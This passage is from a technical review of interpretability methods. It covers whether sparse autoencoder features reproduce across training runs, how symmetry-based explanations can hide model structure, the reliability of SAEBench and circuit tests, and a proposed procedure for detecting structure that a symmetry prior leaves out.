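| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal with the constraint off, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start agrees with its second run much better than an archetypal SAE does, so the constraint reduces agreement. The constraint also makes reconstructions worse, especially for Pythia-160M, a small language model. The last two rows are identical because an archetypal SAE without the constraint is an ordinary SAE, so they are a single control.

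### Runs that converge and runs that never separated

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where they start out different and become more alike. Only stabilization shows that the data are driving the runs towards the same features. To measure it, they recorded the average distance from each feature to its closest match throughout training on 50 million word fragments.

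Archetypal runs with the shared start had a distance of zero throughout. When Brzozowski and Chung randomised the mixing weights and corrections instead, the distance started at about 0.88 and fell to about 0.35. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached about 0.17. Separate runs therefore did converge under the mixture constraint, but more slowly than runs without it.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to archetypal SAEs. A random mixture of thousands of centroids can lie close to the average activation, which would be a poor starting point. A better test would compute each run's centroids from a different sample of the data. The experiments were also small, covering one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not try a range of settings. Even so, two runs that begin with the same dictionary can't show that a constraint makes independent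 runs agree.

A separate problem is that a large average activation makes unrelated features look similar. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Pairs of centroids of real activations had an average cosine of 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160M, and subtracting the average activation brought both almost to zero. If researchers skip this subtraction, any method that keeps features near the centroids will look more stable than it is.

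Fel and colleagues report in the original paper that they standardised their data, which would have removed the average. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. The published experiments may have used other code, so this doesn't prove that the 0.927 is inflated. Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average in their own experiments, so the ablation doesn't depend on whether Fel and colleagues did.

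Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had also reported that archetypal SAEs were better at separating the objects in collages and at matching the directions an image classifier uses. The critique doesn't address those results, but the starting point could have contributed to them too, because the comparisons didn't include an ordinary SAE started from the same centroids.

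### Constraints tested from independent starts

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) proposed a constraint and tested it using different random starts. Each latent in an SAE has an encoder direction w, which reads the activations, and a decoder direction d, which writes to the reconstruction. If the activations are exactly d, the latent should be 1, because one copy of d is the right reconstruction. Ignoring biases, the latent's value is wᵀd, so wᵀd should be 1.

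Ordinary training leaves this number free, and in many SAEs a large group of features has values near zero. Aligned training fixes it at 1 by computing each encoder direction from a freely learned vector a:

w = a + [(1 − aᵀd) / ‖d‖²] d

If d is (1, 0) and a is (0.3, 2), the correction adds 0.7 to the first coordinate. The encoder direction w becomes (1, 2), so wᵀd is 1.

This constraint also holds under every invertible change of coordinates, because the decoder direction d changes like a steering vector and the encoder direction w changes like a probe, which leaves wᵀd the same. An older method, weight tying, makes the two directions equal, and only rotations and reflections preserve that equality. Weight tying also gave worse reconstructions in Brzozowski and Chung's tests.

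On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features, aligned SAEs from different seeds were closer to each other than ordinary SAEs were throughout training. The gap opened early and kept widening. Aligned training also improved the reconstructions and left almost no dead features (features that never activate). Having fewer dead features may explain part of the better agreement, because a dead feature gets little training and may stay near its random starting direction. Comparing only live features would show how much of the gain remains.

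### Stable features with unstable latents

Two SAE training runs could learn identical dictionaries and still assign different concepts to the same input. Take three features of length 1, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The feature at 60 degrees is the exact sum of the other two, so an SAE that allows two active latents can represent an activation in that direction with one latent or with two.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured how closely sparse autoencoders (SAEs) agree in both their dictionaries and their latents. They prove that both become nearly reproducible if reconstruction error is low, the data contain enough different combinations of features, and features that may be active together are close to perpendicular. To move SAEs towards these conditions, they let latents be negative, penalised overlap between the features most relevant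 to an input, and computed the latents in five steps instead of one.

On artificial data from randomly chosen features, the three changes together worked almost perfectly. The average matched cosine between dictionaries rose from 0.606 to 0.999. Agreement on which latents were active, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either, rose from 0.113 to 0.997. Real activations gave mixed results:

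| SAE | Pythia-160M, features | Pythia-160M, active latents | DINOv2, features | DINOv2, active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Negative latents allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With the overlap penalty too | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoding too | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Five-step encoding gave the best reconstructions but the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the more powerful encoder. The results on artificial data were different, which shows that success on invented features is weak evidence about a real network.

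Allowing negative latents was the most successful change for Pythia-160M, though reconstructions were slightly worse on both models. The change assumes a simple symmetry, in which a direction and its opposite belong to one feature, so a single dictionary entry can represent both. The assumption fails if a network uses opposite directions for unrelated concepts, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did.

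The training recipe can matter more than any of these changes. Ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored 0.836 here and 0.542 in Fel and colleagues' experiments. The dictionaries differed in size and in the number of active latents, among other things. A new method's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an ordinary SAE trained the same way.

### Fewer features

Penalising large weights is another simple way to make runs agree more. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, an even smaller language model. By their strict rule, the share of live features that three runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%.

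However, the penalty killed about 90% of the features. With 40 latents active at a time, about 1,700 of the 16,384 features were still alive. The proportion of shared features rose from 2% to 35%, but their number may have only about doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to roughly 600 (35% of 1,700).

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with 1,700 features for comparison. The same control matters for symmetry priors, because an SAE that stores each concept once instead of in four orientations also has a smaller dictionary and could agree better between runs for that reason alone. Erdogan and Lucic made the right comparison by testing ordinary SAEs of the same size as their equivariant ones, but they did not use it to measure agreement between runs.

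### Crowded features come back more often

Training many SAEs takes a lot of computing power, so it would help to predict from one run which features will reappear. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested six simple statistics as predictors on TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

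They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Crowding scored 0.816, and how often a feature is active scored 0.610. All six statistics together scored 0.869. A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M also worked on two larger Pythia models and, after the statistics were rescaled, on GPT-2.

Features in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had reasoned that every SAE run would have to learn the same isolated direction, while different runs could learn different axes in a crowded region. One explanation is that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every run has to represent in detail.

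A less interesting explanation is that crowded features are easier to match under the matching rule. The three directions on a circle are far apart, so two runs can learn sets with no matches between them. If each run instead spread a dozen features evenly around the same circle, they would be 30 degrees apart, and each would be within 15 degrees of a feature in any other run. Two features could then pass the threshold without being the same feature.

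Lim and colleagues tested for this in two ways. They first rotated one of the dictionaries at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys its relation to the other run. Crowding then predicted nothing, with a score of about 0.50. The rotation also destroys any plane that the runs share, so this test can't rule out a densely covered circle. The second test, which handles that case better, checked whether matched features were active on the same words. They were, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. On a densely covered circle, the second-best match should often respond to the same inputs too, so most of the matches seem to be real.

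This result is compatible with the GPT-2 study, where the unstable features shared a region with fewer dimensions, but it was still large enough for them to be far from their nearest neighbours. Both studies presented the data in the same order in every run, which probably makes features easier to match. Lim and colleagues also tested only TopK SAEs, so their predictor may not work for a dictionary that stores a whole family of rotated features as one.

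### Symmetry-based SAEs

No SAE with a built-in input symmetry appears to have passed a test of whether independent training runs learn the same features. Erdogan and Lucic averaged their results over three random seeds and reported how much the scores varied. This shows whether equivariant SAEs are about equally useful from run to run, but dictionaries with different features can get similar scores. There is no published comparison of Gorton's group crosscoders across seeds.

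The closest evidence comes from priors about the shape of concepts. Allowing negative latents improved agreement between training runs on Pythia-160M. Dooms and Gauderis's bilinear autoencoders produced similar overall maps across seeds, but their individual latents matched much less, just as two runs can find the same circle but divide it differently.

A proper test of an equivariant SAE would give each run its own starting weights, data order and fitted rotation matrix. If the canonical orientation is arbitrary, as it is for galaxies, it should also be set separately for each run. Otherwise the runs would share part of the answer before training, as the archetypal SAEs did. Researchers would then match features across runs after the best quarter turn, compare how well they match with the result for randomly rotated dictionaries, and track the match from the first training step. Comparison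 with an ordinary SAE that has the same number of live features would show whether any gain came from the symmetry or just from having fewer features.

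## Testing whether the explanation is still true of the model

Two training runs of a symmetric tool can both produce the same fourth edge detector when the network doesn't have one. Researchers therefore need a separate test of faithfulness, which is whether the explanation matches the network. The first faithfulness tests designed around symmetry apply to simpler explanations, such as saliency maps, which score how much each pixel of an image contributed to a prediction.

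### Explanations that should move with the picture

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, start from a classifier that is exactly invariant to a group G. If it treats a picture and its shifted copy identically, a faithful explanation should reflect that. A saliency map should be equivariant, because the important pixels move with the picture. A list of the most influential training examples, or of the concepts present, should be invariant. For an explanation method e, they define two scores:

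Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s(e(gx), e(x))

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s(e(gx), g e(x))

The sums run over all transformations g, and |G| is the number of transformations. The similarity s is cosine similarity for lists of numbers and the fraction of matching entries for yes-or-no lists, so a perfect score is 1.

The tests covered explanations of classifiers for heart recordings, molecules, 3D shapes, film reviews and images. Several methods scored below 1 even when the classifier was exactly invariant. Gradient Shap, for example, compares each input with a random baseline, which isn't transformed along with the input. A baseline that the symmetry leaves unchanged, such as a plain black picture, avoids this problem. Methods that rank training examples by their effect on the loss were always invariant, because the loss depends only on the classifier's output. Methods that read a middle layer were invariant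 only if that layer was.

Any explanation can be made invariant by averaging it over the group:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx)

For a saliency map, you rotate each map back before averaging:

e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ e(gx)

Crabbé and van der Schaar say that enforcing invariance makes sense only if the model itself is invariant. The formulas work for any model, so a researcher who ignores this condition will see no sign of the mistake in the result.

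### A mark in the corner

Suppose a classifier's score is the brightness of a picture's top-left corner, perhaps because one hospital's scanner leaves a bright mark there. If we list the brightness of the four corners anticlockwise from the top left, a picture with the mark is (1, 0, 0, 0). A saliency map that measures how much the score rises as each corner gets brighter is also (1, 0, 0, 0) for every picture.

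This map is correct, but its equivariance score is only 0.25. A quarter turn moves the mark to the bottom left, but the map still highlights the top left. The cosine is 1 for the unrotated picture and 0 for the three rotated ones.

Averaging the map over the four rotations gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), because rotating the maps back puts the highlight in a different corner each time. This averaged map has a perfect equivariance score, but it doesn't show which corner the classifier uses. It gives all four corners equal importance, even though darkening the top-left corner lowers the classifier's score from 1 to 0 and darkening any other corner has no effect.

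The classifier violates the condition because a quarter turn of the picture also lowers its score from 1 to 0. This is incorrect equivariance, with the classifier's own score in place of the true label. Running the classifier on all four rotations before averaging would have exposed the problem. If the classifier instead summed the brightness of all four corners, its map would be (1, 1, 1, 1), and averaging would not change it.

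Many methods multiply the map by the picture, which makes the error harder to see. The averaged map for the original picture is then (0.25, 0, 0, 0), which highlights the correct corner. After a quarter turn, the map highlights the mark at the bottom left just as strongly, although the mark no longer affects the classifier's score. Checking whether the map's entries add up to the model's score can catch this error. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for explaining vision transformers, is designed to produce maps that meet this condition. Here the entries add up to 0.25 for both pictures, while the scores are 1 and 0. *HiLRP* also has a theorem about when its maps move with the picture, but this theorem, too, holds only under certain conditions.

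Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against assuming that an explanation method that works for an invariant model also works for a nearly invariant one. They followed an image classifier whose predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, while its gradients, on which many saliency maps depend, lost their equivariance. This can happen because a score that changes very little can still have steep slopes. For example, the ripple 0.01 sin(1000t) never moves a score by more than 0.01 from its middle value, but its slope reaches 10.

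### Averaging in newer methods

Researchers have since used averaging to clean up saliency maps. Vision transformers process images in patches, which often leave a grid pattern in the maps. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) suppress this pattern by computing maps for slightly shifted and rotated copies of an image, moving the maps back and averaging them. They acknowledge that the patterns they remove contribute to the model's behaviour, but argue that patterns which look alike for every picture explain little about any one prediction. That is reasonable when explaining why the model classified a picture as a dog, but the removed patterns may be needed to explain why a small shift changes the model's answer.

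*Playing the network backward* (2026) averages importance maps over 50 random copies of a picture, rotated by up to 10 degrees, shifted by up to 5% and mirrored half the time. Small rotations only blur the map, but mirroring can make it misleading. If a classifier uses only the left side of every picture, the averaged map will show both sides as about equally important. The paper presents the averaging as optional smoothing and doesn't claim that it is exact, because the transformations don't form a group. For instance, two 10-degree rotations combine into a 20-degree rotation, which is outside the range.

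Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, change the model instead of the explanation. They point out that two saliency maps can agree even when the model bases its predictions on different evidence. To find the evidence directly, they add regions of a picture one at a time until the model's score for its predicted class reaches 0.7. They then train the model to rank the corresponding regions in the same order when the picture is transformed. In a vision transformer, this raised the stability of the explanations from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. In two other image classifiers, accuracy on transformed pictures rose by only 0.55 and 0.33 points. This training brings the model closer to Crabbé and van der Schaar's condition, but the explanation then describes the retrained model rather than the original.

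### What the usual checks can miss

A dictionary can hide structure just as an averaged map can, and each of the common checks on SAEs can fail to detect this.

Reconstruction error mainly reflects common features. In one artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, where all features were equally common, an SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of 3,200 true features, while a TopK SAE found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, the TopK SAE found only 43%, and all the SAEs missed most of the rare ones. If a symmetry fails only on unusual inputs, a low average error is weak evidence that the tool has captured the failure.

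A more direct check replaces the activations with their reconstructions and runs the rest of the model. Researchers often report the damage as

(loss with reconstructions − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where the last term comes from replacing the activations with zeros. If the three losses are 3.2, 3.0 and 11.0, the damage is 0.2/8, or 2.5%. Replacing everything with zeros is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. The average also hides rare failures. Suppose a symmetric tool removes information that the model needs for one word in 10,000, and that the loss on that word rises by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.0005, which adds about 0.006 percentage points to the damage.

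Erdogan and Lucic ran a substitution test on their two small networks that compress and redraw pictures of shapes. The equivariant SAEs tended to do better than the others, so building in the symmetry did not harm the model's overall behaviour in these networks. A linear map had also described rotation almost perfectly in both. For the galaxy and blood-cell models, where the linear map fit less well, they report reconstruction errors and probing scores but no substitution test.

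Probing tests whether someone can read a property from the latents, not whether the model uses it. Partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones, and Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A tool can also score better on probes by discarding information that the model uses. Equivariant SAEs may be an example, since they give better probes but worse reconstructions.

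Interventions provide stronger evidence because they change what the model does. The RAVEL test swaps latents to make a model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. But partly random SAEs can match trained ones on this test too. The test involves learning which latents to swap, so a large dictionary may contain enough combinations of latents for the edit to work even if no single feature is meaningful.

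A control on an untrained model shows which results don't depend on learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They had another language model describe each latent and tested how well the descriptions predicted when it was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the trained and random versions scored about the same. But the latents in the random models responded mostly to one or a few specific words or word fragments, while those in the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues also note that the substitution test makes no sense for a random model, which predicts text badly whatever activations it receives.

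A symmetry can be real even if it also appears in an untrained model. An untrained convolutional network is already roughly equivariant to shifts, so a tool's finding that symmetry there is not an error.

A compact proof would be stricter than any of these checks, but it requires a full account of the computation, which nobody has for a large model.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Even a suitable test may be too noisy to separate two similar SAEs. Chanin ran each test in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The spread in scores shows how far apart two SAEs must score before the difference is reliable.

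| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The tests in the last two rows delete latents and measure the effect on probes. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men, and tests whether deleting the latents for gender removes the bias. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether deleting the latents for one profession damages the probe for that profession more than the others.

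Chanin found problems besides noise in both tests. With 500 latents deleted, scores fell as the SAEs were trained for longer. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features of artificial data, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal, even at the test's standard setting. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

Probing was more reliable, but its scores can saturate. On the artificial data, probes with 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, even though the average match between the SAEs' dictionaries and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Different tests ranked similar SAEs almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for very different SAEs.

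None of the SAEBench tests that Chanin audited compares a model's behaviour on original and transformed inputs. An SAE that wrongly imposes a symmetry could therefore score well on all of them.

### Circuits that are consistent but not specific

Checks on circuits have a similar gap. Researchers usually test only whether removing a circuit harms the model's performance on a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also ask whether the same parts matter from one example of the task to the next, and whether they matter more for this task than for others.

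The researchers studied five language models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model affected the answer and kept the 10% with the largest effects. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept for at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) and once with single neurons.

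| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific to their task. On most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, so it would have passed the usual test. But removing the circuit for a different task did about as much harm. In one model, the circuits for the six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole blocks of neurons. Neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent, and circuits of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B were much the same.

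A second method of estimating importance gave the same overall pattern but selected different components. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method affected the circuit more than changing the task did.

Symmetry priors make the units of an explanation coarser. A feature that covers an edge in all four orientations may recur more often across examples and training runs than one that covers a single orientation. But if the model uses the orientations for different purposes, the broader feature will be less specific. A researcher who reports better consistency should also report whether removing a feature still harms the relevant task more than unrelated ones.

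### A procedure for detecting hidden structure

A direct test for hidden structure is to compare a tool with the prior to one without it, then check whether the model's computation depends on the difference in what they find. For an SAE and the four quarter turns, the test could go as follows.

The two versions of the SAE should have the same number of features, the same number of active latents and the same kind of encoder, and both should see rotated inputs. Each version needs several training runs. Erdogan and Lucic's comparisons largely met these conditions.

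**2. Examine what only the free version explains.** Subtract the symmetric reconstruction from the free one:

r(x) = x̂_free(x) − x̂_sym(x)

Some of this remainder is chance, since two free SAEs also differ from each other, so the difference between two free runs provides a baseline. The rest may include structure that respects the symmetry but that the symmetric SAE failed to learn. To separate it out, undo the rotations and average, using the matrix M that represents a quarter turn:

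r̄(x) = ¼ Σ M⁻ᵖ r(gᵖx), for p = 0, 1, 2, 3

The part that breaks the symmetry is v(x) = r(x) − r̄(x).

In the network whose fourth edge detector is missing, a free SAE can reproduce the responses 5, 5, 5 and 0, while a strictly equivariant one gives 3.75 for every orientation. The equivariant SAE leaves remainders of 1.25 for the three working detectors and −3.75 for the missing one. These average to zero, so all of the remainder breaks the symmetry. Sorting the pictures by the length of v would put those with light on the right first and point to the missing detector. In a real network, M is inexact and adds its own errors, so a large v is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that there is hidden structure.

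Erdogan and Lucic compared the total errors of the two kinds of SAE but published no analysis of what the free SAEs explained that the others did not. A good first step would be to examine the poorer reconstructions from their galaxy and blood-cell SAEs.

**3. Testing whether the remainder affects the outputs.** This test subtracts v from the model's real activations and runs the remaining layers. In the example, every detector then gives 3.75 for its own edge, including the one that should be silent. The control subtracts the v of a different picture, scaled to the same length. Random directions are a weaker control, because most of them may not affect the outputs. The results should focus on the inputs with the largest v, since an average over all inputs could hide the effect.

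If subtracting v changes the outputs much more than the control does, the prior is leaving out something the model uses. A small effect is harder to interpret, because later layers may compensate for the change or the model may not need the information for the chosen inputs. No published study of a symmetric SAE appears to include this test. The substitution test on the shape networks replaced whole reconstructions, so it didn't isolate the remainder. Li and Subramani ran a similar test on circuits, removing the parts shared by two tasks separately from the parts unique to each. The unique parts were specific to their task only for addition.

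**4. Control with a wrong group of the same size.** This control shows whether the benefits come from the right symmetry or from having any constraint at all. The wrong group must be one the model doesn't respect. For example, mirror images and the half turn also form a group of four, but a galaxy classifier may respect it just as well as quarter turns. One alternative is to arrange the pictures in random cycles of four and treat each picture as a "quarter turn" of the one before. This is a valid action of C4 on the data, but it has nothing to do with rotation. Unrelated pictures have little in common, so this control is easy to beat. Cycles of similar-looking pictures would make a harder test.

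If the SAE with the wrong group gives equally good probes or is equally consistent between runs, the symmetry doesn't explain those gains. The wrong group should also leave a larger remainder, and that remainder should affect the outputs more. If it doesn't, there is little reason to think the chosen group describes the model.

Nobody appears to have published this control for an interpretability tool. Adly's comparison of networks with the right and wrong rotational symmetry is the closest in design, but it measured how well the networks learned a task, not how well a tool described them. Schlesinger and colleagues use shuffled pairs as a baseline, but only to test the model's symmetry rather than a tool built on that symmetry.
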